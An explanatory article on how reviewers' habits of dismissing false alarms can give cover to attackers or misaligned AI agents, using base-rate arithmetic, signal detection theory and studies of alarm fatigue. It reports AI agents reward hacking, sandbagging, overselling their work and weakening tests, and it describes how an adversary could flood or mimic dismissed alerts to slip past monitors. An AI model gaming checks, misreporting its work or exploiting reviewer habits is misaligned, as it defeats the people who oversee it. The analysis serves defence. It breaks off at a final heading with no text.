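# How habits of dismissing false alarms can give cover to adversaries and misaligned AI agents

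## What is a learned dismissal habit?

An AI agent is a language model with software tools. It plans a task, acts on a computer, looks at the result and acts again. Companies give agents work that involves private data, live software and other people's accounts, and an agent can do far more in an hour than a person can follow. So oversight often relies on alerts. A monitor, which may be a person or a second AI model, checks the agent's activity for misconduct and raises an alert when something deserves a closer look. A reviewer, also a person or a model, then decides what to do about it.

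A dismissal habit is a learned tendency to treat a kind of alert or activity as harmless without examining the case at hand. Reviewers can develop one because real misconduct is rare, so most alerts turn out to concern harmless activity. Someone who has dismissed fifty alerts about deleted files will probably not study the fifty-first as closely as the first. Hospitals have long known a similar problem, called "alert fatigue", but there the danger is accidental. With AI agents, an outside attacker or a misaligned agent (one that pursues something its developers or users do not want) could deliberately hide its actions among those that reviewers have learned to ignore.

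### One alert, from action to verdict

OpenAI runs a monitor on agents that use its Astra models. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes the user's side, and its *Misalignment monitoring* describes the technical side.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a folder of old database backups. A monitor reviews the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it misread its instructions in ways that could do damage by transferring sensitive data, accessing it, or making destructive changes. Deleting backups is destructive, so the monitor pauses the conversation. The folder may already be gone, because the monitor works asynchronously and doesn't check actions before the agent takes them.

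The developer now opens "Review findings", reads the explanation, and compares it with the original request and the agent's recent actions. OpenAI advises leaving the task stopped if the developer can't tell whether it should continue. A developer who is satisfied can let the agent continue, where the product offers that option. The monitor stays active and can pause the work again. OpenAI states that a flag means the actions need review, not that the agent disobeyed, and that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

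Earlier verdicts can influence later ones at several points along this path, most obviously through the developer's memory. After ten pauses that turned out to be false alarms, the developer is likely to expect the eleventh to be one too. The published instructions call for a careful comparison but don't describe anything that enforces it.

The monitor may also take into account a user's earlier decisions to continue, but OpenAI does not describe whether it does. If it does, the user's earlier permission counts as evidence about the next action, which is sometimes appropriate.

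OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar monitor on an internal model that works alone for very long periods. That monitor could also pause a session, and the user could continue after a false trigger. The first version was deliberately conservative, and the company has since tuned the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions "without weakening the safeguards". But somebody has to judge which interruptions were unnecessary, and those judgements affect what the monitor flags from then on.

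Organisations can also have alerts sent to their own systems, where a different reviewer may handle them. The first message holds only an identification number. The customer's software then fetches the details, and OpenAI warns that the "reason" field may be empty, or may hold a description of a category and no full report. A security team that receives a bare category has little to go on at first except what that category meant last time. (This is an inference from the design. The team can still look up the agent's actions in its own records, if it kept them and has the time.)

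OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the company's layers of review in order: activation probes (detectors that work on a model's internal signals), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. If each layer passes on only what still looks suspicious, a person never sees a case that an early layer dismissed.

### Hits, misses and where to draw the line

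Any observer who sorts activity into "threat" and "harmless" can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Observer answers "threat" | Observer answers "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Real misconduct | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless activity | False positive (false alarm) | Correct rejection |

The backup example has two observers in sequence, the monitor and the developer who reviews its alert. If the developer did want the backups deleted, the monitor's pause was a false positive and the developer's decision to continue was a correct rejection. If the agent had misread the request and the developer let it continue anyway, the monitor's alert was a hit and the developer's decision was a miss. The result for the whole system is then a miss, just as it would have been without an alert.

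Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar research, describes how an observer's answers end up in these four cells. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short primer. The theory treats each case as a point on a line that measures how suspicious it looks. Harmless cases cluster towards the low end and misconduct towards the high end, but the clusters overlap, because some honest deletions look very suspicious and some sabotage looks like routine maintenance. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two clusters. The decision criterion is the point on the line beyond which the observer answers "threat".

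Both numbers come from two rates: H, the share of real threats that the observer catches, and F, the share of harmless cases that the observer wrongly calls threats. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a neuroscience paper, gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. An observer with a criterion c of zero leans towards neither answer, and one with a positive c leans towards "harmless".

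Now take an invented reviewer who judges 100 cases of misconduct and 100 harmless cases. (Nobody meets that much misconduct in practice, but it keeps the sums easy.)

| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False positives | Correct rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84 | 16 | 16 | 84 | 2 | 0 |
| After demanding more evidence | 50 | 50 | 2 | 98 | 2 | 1 |
| After losing sensitivity instead | 69 | 31 | 31 | 69 | 1 | 0 |

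The reviewer who demands more evidence can still tell misconduct from housekeeping as well as before, since d′ is still 2. But misses have tripled, while false positives have fallen from 16 to 2. A loss of sensitivity would instead lower hits and raise false positives.

Demanding more evidence can also be a sound response to experience. For a reviewer who considers both kinds of error equally bad, a criterion of 1 is correct when harmless cases outnumber misconduct by about 7.4 to 1. (The ratio is e raised to the power d′ × c, here e².) If a miss is 7.4 times as bad as a false positive, the correct criterion goes back to zero. But this reasoning holds only if future misconduct is as rare as past misconduct and looks the same, and an adversary can deliberately change both.

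Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that either change lowers the detection rate, so a count of missed incidents can't distinguish them without the false positive rate. If that rate starts near zero, it can barely fall, and the two explanations become indistinguishable. Their point concerns laboratory studies of people who watch for rare targets, but it applies equally to an employer who judges reviewers by misses alone.

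The theory also assumes that the observer looks at the evidence. A developer who lets a paused task continue without opening the findings has no evidence about that case, and so no sensitivity to it. In the logs, this approval looks the same as one from a reviewer who read the findings carefully but required strong evidence to stop the task.

### Four things people call alert fatigue

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, described alert fatigue as poorly defined, and that has not changed much. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey about the teams that monitor organisations' networks, defines it as emerging when measured quantities such as the false positive rate exceed what a site tolerates. *Integrating clinical decision support systems,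 nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a medical review, defines it as frequent overriding of alerts together with a shift from deliberate to rule-of-thumb thinking. Neither definition separates the causes of alert fatigue, which matter a lot to how dismissal habits can give cover to adversaries and misaligned AI agents.

One cause is habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. Because the repetition itself weakens the response, a new colour or sound may restore it for a while. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. They did not find the same decline in their own data on six newly introduced reminders.

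Tiredness differs from a learned dismissal habit. It depends on how much a reviewer has had to decide lately, and rest or a lighter load should relieve it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe how repeated approval requests wear down scrutiny until review becomes reflexive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard on a coding agent can be less safe if it passes five hundred actions a day to its human reviewer than if it passes five, because every request uses up attention and makes the reviewer more likely to rubber-stamp.

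A reviewer who isn't tired may also dismiss alerts because they don't find them reliable. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a participant said of a record system's ineffective alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". This clinician was reasonably discounting an unreliable signal. Better alerts might change their mind, but sleep or a new alert sound would not.

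These causes are hard to separate from outside, as Ancker and colleagues' study of records from 112 primary care clinicians shows. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely with each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Workload, which the researchers measured roughly by patients and visits per year, made no detectable difference. They had grouped repeats under "cognitive overload", meaning too much information to sort through. But repeats seldom contain anything new, so discounting fits the results about as well.

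Finally, a dismissal can be made into a explicit rule, as when a security team sets its software to drop every alert about a certain backup program, or a hospital ward switches an alarm off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitoring, reports cases in which hospitals intentionally disabled or avoided alarms because nurses had previously experienced unsustainable fatigue. In signal detection theory, such a rule is a criterion that no amount of evidence can meet. Software can also turn a person's habits into rules. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes systems that suppress alerts for each prescriber based on how that prescriber has responded to past alerts.

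Habituation, discounting and written rules count as dismissal habits here because each applies to a particular kind of alert. Tiredness alone does not count, because an exhausted reviewer is careless about everything. An adversary can exploit a dismissal habit by resembling whatever the reviewer has stopped examining, whereas exploiting tiredness depends on good timing.

### The threat in three claims

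The argument that dismissal habits give cover is a chain, and each link can break separately:

1. Monitors and reviewers learn to dismiss some alerts or activity without examining the case.
2. Their dismissals are predictable.
3. An adversary can do harm through actions that fall inside what they dismiss.

Learning to dismiss is the most familiar of these, and on its own it shows only that reviewers will miss things. Those misses give an attacker cover when they are predictable. For example, two hypothetical reviewers might each dismiss half of all alerts. The first does so at random, so an attacker who needs five separate actions to slip past has about a 3% chance of succeeding. The second dismisses every alert about deleted files and examines everything else properly, so an attacker who needs only deletions succeeds every time. Their average dismissal rate would not reveal this difference.

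An adversary can exploit a dismissal habit only if two more conditions hold. First, the harmful act must be able to pass for the harmless kind that reviewers dismiss. Destroying backups can look like housekeeping, but sending a customer database to a stranger is hard to mistake for anything innocent. Second, the adversary must know, guess or stumble on what reviewers ignore. OpenAI observed that a model working over long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system and work around it. That system was automated, and OpenAI did not measure whether an agent could learn a human reviewer's habits in the same way, so extending the finding to human reviewers is an inference.

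An adversary can use a dismissal habit passively or actively. Passive use means making a harmful act fit a habit that already exists. This takes knowledge and some patience, and it leaves no trace before the harmful act because the adversary caused none of the earlier false alarms. Active use means first creating the habit by causing harmless alerts until reviewers stop examining them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats fatigue and flooding attacks on human reviewers as established ideas in its field. Active use is riskier because each deliberate false alarm gives someone another chance to look closely and wonder why there are so many.

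Some cases fall between the two. If an agent does honest work for months but triggers the monitor every few days, its reviewer learns to dismiss the alerts, even though nobody planned it. If an attacker later takes control of the agent, or an update leaves it misaligned, the reviewer already has the habit.

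## Why are most alerts about rare misconduct false?

When misconduct is rare, most alerts are false even if the monitor is good. Harmless sessions so outnumber bad ones that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more alerts than catching every bad one.

### The arithmetic of 100,000 sessions

Precision is the share of alerts that are true. We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate it from the base rate b (the share of sessions that contain misconduct), the monitor's hit rate H and its false positive rate F.

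precision = (b × H) / (b × H + (1 − b) × F)

The numerator is the share of all sessions that contain misconduct and raise an alert. The denominator also includes the harmless sessions that raise an alert, so it covers every alert.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions past a monitor that catches 98% of misconduct and flags 5% of harmless sessions.

| | Base rate of 2% | Base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
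|---|---|---|
| Sessions with misconduct | 2,000 | 10 |
| True alerts | 1,960 | about 10 |
| False alarms | 4,900 | about 5,000 |
| Precision | 29% | 0.2% |

The monitor is equally good in both columns, and the number of false alarms hardly changes. But a reviewer who opens twenty alerts a day will find about six real cases a day at the higher base rate and about one every 26 days at the lower one.

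An alert from this monitor is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of misconduct by H/F, which is about 20. But if the odds were 1 in 10,000 before the alert, they are still only about 1 in 500 after it.

The formula also shows that reducing false positives would help more than improving detection. At the lower base rate, perfect detection would add an average of 0.2 true alerts per 100,000 sessions, while halving the false positive rate would remove 2,500 false alarms. For half of all alerts to be true, the monitor could flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless sessions.

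### Axelsson's security officer

The argument comes from Stefan Axelsson's 1999 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which applied Bayes' theorem to software that watches computers for break-ins. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging the probability of a particular case. If a medical test is 99% accurate and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

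Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers and one security officer. The computers produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in about ten records each, so about 1 record in 50,000 comes from an intrusion. If intrusion detection software wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 100,000 and catches every intrusion, two thirds of its alerts are true. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alerts are still true. But if it wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alerts are true, even if it catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limit how useful such software can be. Several detectors with published results had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high.

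At ten records per event, that 2% corresponds to about 100 false alarms a day. Axelsson thought that low precision would "teach" the officer to ignore alarms even when there were few enough to investigate them all. Axelsson acknowledged that this was a belief, since nobody had tested it in computer security and the nearest evidence came from places like power stations, paper mills and large ships. Axelsson also repeated old security lore that an attacker should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

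When a monitor raises no alert, it is nearly always right, but this is weak evidence that the monitor works. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a monitor that never raised an alert would be right in about 99.99% of sessions.

### How good are monitors of AI agents?

Axelsson had to assume most of the inputs. For AI agents there are some measurements.

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, published a dataset called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) in October 2025. It contains 10,919 records, from 21 models, of agents working on software and research tasks. METR wanted known examples of bad behaviour, mainly reward hacking and sandbagging, to test its monitors on. Reward hacking is cheating on a task to get a better score. For example, one agent that was asked to make a program run faster tampered with the clock that the scoring software used. Sandbagging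 is deliberately doing worse than one could.

The 103 cases of reward hacking in MALT occurred naturally. METR found them by looking for odd scores and suspicious keywords, with some help from AI models, and people reviewed each one. METR found no natural examples of serious sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model delete any mention of those instructions from the reasoning. This produced 1,505 runs. Reviewers also confirmed 1,014 runs as harmless.

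METR's monitors read each transcript in chunks and gave it a score from 0 to 10. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because that was roughly the rate its staff could handle during an evaluation.

These results look better than they would in ordinary use, because misconduct is much more common in MALT. At METR's rates, 103 cheating runs and 1,014 harmless ones would produce about 90 true alerts and 51 false ones, a precision of 64%. If only 1 in 10,000 runs involved cheating, the same monitor would have a precision below 0.2%. METR warns that the frequencies in MALT are not base rates, since it went looking for bad behaviour.

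MALT is also too small to show that a monitor's false positive rate is low enough for detecting very rare misconduct. Even if a monitor flagged none of the 1,014 harmless runs, its real false positive rate could be as high as 0.3%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3/n when n runs produce no false alarms. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 confirmed harmless runs with no false alarms. METR has another 8,229 runs that it presumes are harmless, but it expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, which is far too many for this purpose.

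The detection rates also have problems. METR notes that its prompted sandbagging is often obvious and that agents may be capable of much subtler sandbagging, some of which might leave nothing suspicious in the transcript. Its monitors also missed some blatant cases. The agent that tampered with the clock received a score of 0 from one monitor, along with praise for its "valid algorithmic optimizations".

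Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran METR's tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. They changed METR's prompt as little as they could to keep the comparison fair. Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to do the task. At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

The 98% in the worked example comes from *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, OpenTools' summary of their study. The summary gives that figure for GPT-5, which was also METR's best monitor, so the rise from 87% to 98% probably doesn't mean newer models are better at this. METR had warned that its reward hacking estimates were noisy because it had so few cases.

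Developers can also make false alarms more common by training monitors to find more misconduct. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Under their first two reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. A later scheme, which rewarded the auditor for doing better than another investigation of the same model, was harder to exploit, but they still had to include harmless models in training to keep false positives low.

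### How often do agents misbehave?

Base rates have to come from ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the others from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

An AI judge compared each session with written descriptions of two behaviours. "Overselling" means telling the user that work is more complete or more thoroughly checked than it is. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a test or review process without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into a live product.

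| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The 2% in the worked example is therefore realistic for some users and far too high for others. Almost half of the severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat came from a single user, possibly because that user had set explicit review rules for the agents to break. (An agent can't evade a review that doesn't exist.)

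These figures count the judge's verdicts, and the judge is also a monitor that can raise false alarms. If it wrongly labelled 1% of harmless sessions as severe, about half of the severe monitor evasion cases it found in SWE-chat would be false alarms. Zhang tried to prevent such errors by spot-checking severe cases while developing the judge's instructions, and by having another model argue that the behaviour was absent.

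The published percentages imply that the judge found at most one case of severe monitor evasion in Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, so its false positive rate on those sessions must have been far below 5%, though it could be higher on SWE-chat. A judge this strict presumably misses more real cases, but nobody knows how many more. Zhang reports that lies by omission were particularly hard to spot, because the judge had to check the whole transcript to confirm that something was missing.

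A stricter monitor could wrongly flag fewer than 5% of harmless sessions. Suppose one flags only 0.1% of them but catches just 70% of misconduct. If 2% of sessions involve misconduct, 93% of its alerts are true, and a reviewer has good reason to take them seriously. If only 1 in 10,000 sessions does, the monitor raises 7 true alerts and about 100 false ones per 100,000 sessions. That is far fewer than 5,000 false alarms, but more than nine in ten alerts are still false.

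The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration. Zhang measured agents that cut corners and exaggerated, and neither Zhang nor METR estimated how often agents in ordinary use commit deliberate sabotage. Such an estimate would be hard to make from transcripts alone. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that one agent might fail a test by mistake while another fails it on purpose (sandbagging), so the correct label depends on the agent as well as on what it did. A monitor can mistake either kind of failure for the other.

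Base rates of misconduct also change. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. When misconduct becomes rarer, each alert is less likely to be correct unless false alarms fall too. If misconduct fell from 2% of sessions to 0.2%, the precision of the monitor in the worked example would drop from 29% to 4%. Reviewers would see more false alarms between real cases and would have better grounds for ignoring alerts.

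### Counting misconduct without catching it

Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. They concluded that the AI auditors they tested don't seem feasible where catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is.

An estimate can tolerate false alarms because it can subtract them. If an organisation knows H and F, it can rearrange the arithmetic to get the base rate from the share of sessions that raise an alert:

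b = (share flagged − F) / (H − F)

In the example with 2,000 bad sessions, the monitor flags 6.86% of all sessions. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate leaves 1.86%. Dividing that by 0.93, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, shows that 2% of sessions are bad, without anyone having to work out which alerts were true.

But the formula breaks down when misconduct is very rare. With 10 bad sessions in 100,000, the monitor raises about 5,000 false alarms, and that number typically varies by chance by about 70 between batches, so ten true alerts are too few to stand out. A small error in F distorts the estimate even more. If the real false positive rate is 5.1% and the organisation believes it is 5%, the formula gives about 118 bad sessions instead of 10. At a base rate of 2%, the same error gives an estimate of 2.1%, which hardly matters.

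So Hall and Thompson's conclusion seems right for fairly common behaviour, such as the corner-cutting in SWE-chat. But with a 5% false positive rate, their auditors would struggle even to count the rarest kinds of misconduct.

### When is it reasonable to ignore an alert?

According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every alert is costly for a security team because so many are false, but ignoring alerts makes the detection system useless.

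A simple rule gives a starting point. Let p be the probability that an alert is true, C the cost of examining it, and L the loss if it is true and the reviewer dismisses it. Examining the alert is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

With a precision of 29%, reviewing the average alert is worthwhile if a miss would cost more than about 3.5 times as much as the review. With a precision of 0.2%, a miss would have to cost about 500 times as much. If a review takes $50 of someone's time, the reviewer should then ignore the average alert unless a miss would cost more than about $25,000. A stolen customer database could easily cost that much, while a deleted test file probably wouldn't, so two reviewers with equally unreliable monitors can be right to treat their alerts differently.

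At fifteen minutes per alert, reviewers would need about 1,250 hours to examine all of the roughly 5,000 alerts, and they would find ten real cases. At the higher base rate, they would spend less than an hour for each real case.

The rule assumes that a review always uncovers the truth. If reviewers recognise only half of the real cases they examine, each review prevents half as much loss, so a miss has to cost about 1,000 times as much as a review to justify the review. A hurried review takes less time than a proper one, but it may find too little to justify even that time.

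The rule also applies to each individual alert, which may be far more or less likely to be true than the average. Ideally, the monitor's score would help a reviewer tell alerts that are likely to be true from those that are almost certainly false. But METR found that its monitors rarely used the middle of the scale, so their scores offered little help. A reviewer without useful scores will probably sort alerts by type and learn, for example, that alerts about deleted files always turn out to be false.

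That lesson may rest on less evidence than it seems to. After fifty false alarms about deleted files and no true ones, the share of true alerts could still be as high as about 6%. If missing real misconduct is 100 times as bad as reviewing an alert, the reviewer should keep examining these alerts until fewer than 1% are true, and fifty false alarms aren't enough to show that. About 300 would be enough if future alerts resemble past ones, but an adversary can deliberately make them different.

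The reviewer spends the time examining alerts, but the loss from missed misconduct usually falls on an employer or a customer. A reviewer who leaves other people's losses out of the formula will stop examining alerts much too early.

### Sending alerts to a second monitor

One remedy is to have a second monitor screen the alerts before they reach a person. Misconduct is much more common among the alerts than among the original sessions, so the second monitor starts from a higher base rate.

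Suppose the second monitor also catches 98% of misconduct and flags 5% of harmless sessions, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's. At a base rate of 2%, it passes on 1,921 true alerts and 245 false ones, which raises precision from 29% to 89%. At 1 in 10,000, it passes on about 10 true alerts and 250 false ones, so precision is about 4%. Reviewing an alert is then worthwhile if a miss is at least about 27 times as bad as a review, down from about 500 times with one monitor. A third monitor of the same quality would raise precision to about 43%.

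Each monitor also misses some real cases, and a later one can't recover what an earlier one dismissed. The loss is small if each monitor catches 98% of real cases, since three in a row still catch 94%. But if each catches 80%, as in Hall and Thompson's tests on sandbagging, three in a row catch only 51%.

The bigger problem is that the monitors' mistakes are probably related. If the second monitor is the same model with the same instructions and the same transcript, it will mostly repeat the first one's verdicts, and precision will stay close to 0.2%. Partly shared mistakes are nearly as bad. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 false alarms would look like misconduct to any model that read the transcript, perhaps because a manager had approved a deletion by phone. The second monitor would flag all 1,000, plus 5% of the other 4,000, which makes 1,200 false alarms and a precision of 0.8%. A third monitor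 would leave 1,010. Adding more monitors won't bring the number below 1,000 until one of them has information that isn't in the transcript, which in this example means someone has to ask the manager.

An organisation that assumes independence will also underestimate how many false alarms it will get. It might multiply 5% by 5%, expect 250 false alarms, and then blame its reviewers for being slow when 1,200 arrive.

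Monitors can also share a tendency to dismiss real misconduct. When METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, it used AI models to read the agents' transcripts, because there were about 1,300 of them and many were millions of tokens long. In a warning that Hall and Thompson quote, METR said one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. If several monitors accept the same persuasive explanation, their agreement adds very little evidence that the agent did nothing wrong.

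Zhang's project took some precautions against shared mistakes. Anthropic's Opus 5 was the judge. During development, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol checked severe verdicts and had to write the strongest case for innocence before deciding. The models' different training and tasks should make them less likely to make the same mistakes. But both used the same transcript, so neither had information about anything that happened outside it.

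## Do false alarms and rare targets make people miss real ones?

Frequent false alarms can weaken people's response to later alarms, which is called the cry-wolf effect. People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without any alarms, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Rare misconduct could expose a reviewer to both effects, because most alerts would be false and real cases would be scarce. The evidence comes from students, nurses, air traffic controllers, drivers, luggage screeners and radiologists, so applying it to people who watch AI agents is an inference.

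### Cancelled threats

The psychologist Breznitz studied false alarms by threatening people with electric shocks, and described the experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In one version, three successive warnings led up to the shock. Participants had three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began.

Breznitz created a false alarm by cancelling the threat before any shock came. When the same people were threatened again, they showed less fear than the first time.

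People can be less afraid and still take precautions, such as putting on a seat belt. So Breznitz also tried to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on self-protection, in one experiment by limiting the time people had to decide. Later researchers mostly measured what people did when an alarm sounded.

### Ignoring some alarms or all of them

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded roughly as often as the alarms were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% took an all-or-none approach. Bliss's 1993 dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, also tested 138 students and found that the urgency of an alarm and the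 difficulty of the main task had modest effects on response rates too.

Probability matching is a poor way to be right if nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. If a share p of alarms is true and someone responds to a random share r of them, the share of correct decisions is:

correct = r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p)

When p and r are both 25%, this comes to 62.5%, while ignoring every alarm would give 75%. But someone who ignores every alarm misses every real event the alarms signal, whereas the matcher catches a quarter of them.

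Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, looked more closely at individuals. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. About six containers a minute arrived for inspection, and an alarm system showed a green or red light for each. Students had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass, while also doing sums to order chemicals.

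In every condition, the alarm system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers changed only the share of containers that were faulty. By Bayes' theorem, raising that share from about 5% to about 82% raised the proportion of alarms that were correct from 10% to 90%. Students practised on 100 containers and then saw the exact figures for their system.

When 10% of alarms were true, students responded to only about 16% of them by the end, but they responded to nearly all when 70% or more were true. In the groups where 50% or fewer of the alarms were true, the average response rates looked like almost perfect probability matching, which means responding to alarms about as often as they are true. But individual students varied widely. Of the 35 in those groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 responded to some, and three responded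 to every one.

So an average response rate can hide the reviewers from whom an adversary would benefit most, just as an average dismissal rate can.

The students who ignored nearly all alarms may have been responding sensibly to the scoring. They gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for either a miss or a false alarm. When fewer than half of the alarms were real, ignoring every alarm earned the most points and left more time for the sums. Manzey and colleagues called this strategy rational, but not in terms of safety. An employer who considers a miss much worse than a wasted check has to tell reviewers so, because a simple count of correct decisions rewards them for ignoring alarms.

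False alarms can also slow people down before they stop responding altogether. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which means assuming nothing is wrong when there is no alarm. Reviewers can miss misconduct either because they dismiss true alerts (low compliance) or because they don't look for what the monitor failed to flag (high reliance).

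Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, defined both as shifts in the decision criterion c:

compliance = c without the aid − c after an alarm

reliance = c after silence − c without the aid

Suppose a reviewer working without a monitor has a criterion of 0.5. If an alert lowers the criterion to −0.3, compliance is the size of that drop, 0.8, and the reviewer needs much less evidence to call something misconduct. After many false alarms, an alert might lower the criterion only to 0.4. Compliance is then 0.1, and the alert hardly affects the verdict.

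In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the trials the gauge left its safe range, and the student had to report this failure. One group worked unaided, and the other three had an automated aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure.

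| Group | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Correct silences | Students' d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect aid | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 3.20 |
| Aid prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 2.04 |
| Aid prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 2.61 |

Misses reduced reliance, as expected, but so did false alarms. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms followed the target much less accurately than students with the perfect aid, even while the aid was silent. This suggests that the students with the false-alarm-prone aid kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did.

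The reported response rates don't show much crying wolf, though. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms still reported 93% of the failures it announced, compared with 96% for those with the perfect aid. They also agreed with 35% of its false alarms, which accounts for most of the fall in d′. So the aid did more harm by convincing students of failures that hadn't happened than by making them ignore real ones. (Failures occurred in half of all trials, so the students had good reason to take alarms seriously.)

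Manzey and colleagues didn't find that false alarms reduced reliance, but they hadn't designed their experiments to look for this. In their first experiment, students trusted the green light when it reliably meant that a container was good, no matter how many false alarms the system had raised.

### Nurses who hear hundreds of alarms

Laboratory studies last an hour or two and use students. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at work for 210 hours. About 87% of the patient alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more such alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm.

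This looks like a cry-wolf effect, but the nurses may have been busier when there were more alarms. A larger study by the same group did not replicate the finding. For *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children over about 550 hours. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms, about 0.4%, needed action. The number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours had no detectable association with response time.

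Nurses' response times varied with other factors. They typically responded to alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms in about one minute and to other alarms in about ten minutes. They also responded faster to children whose earlier alarms had required intervention. Nurses with less than a year of experience responded about twice as fast as their colleagues. Response times rose by about 15% with each hour of a shift.

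The difference between new and experienced nurses may arise because nurses learn over months that most alarms don't matter, or because experienced nurses are better at judging which children can wait. Slower responses later in a shift could be due to tiredness rather than a habit of dismissing alarms. The fast responses to lethal rhythms suggest that nurses dismiss alarms selectively. This is sensible on a ward, where nobody chooses which alarms an illness triggers, but an adversary can choose to trigger the kind that people tend to dismiss.

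### Warnings lose attention through repetition alone

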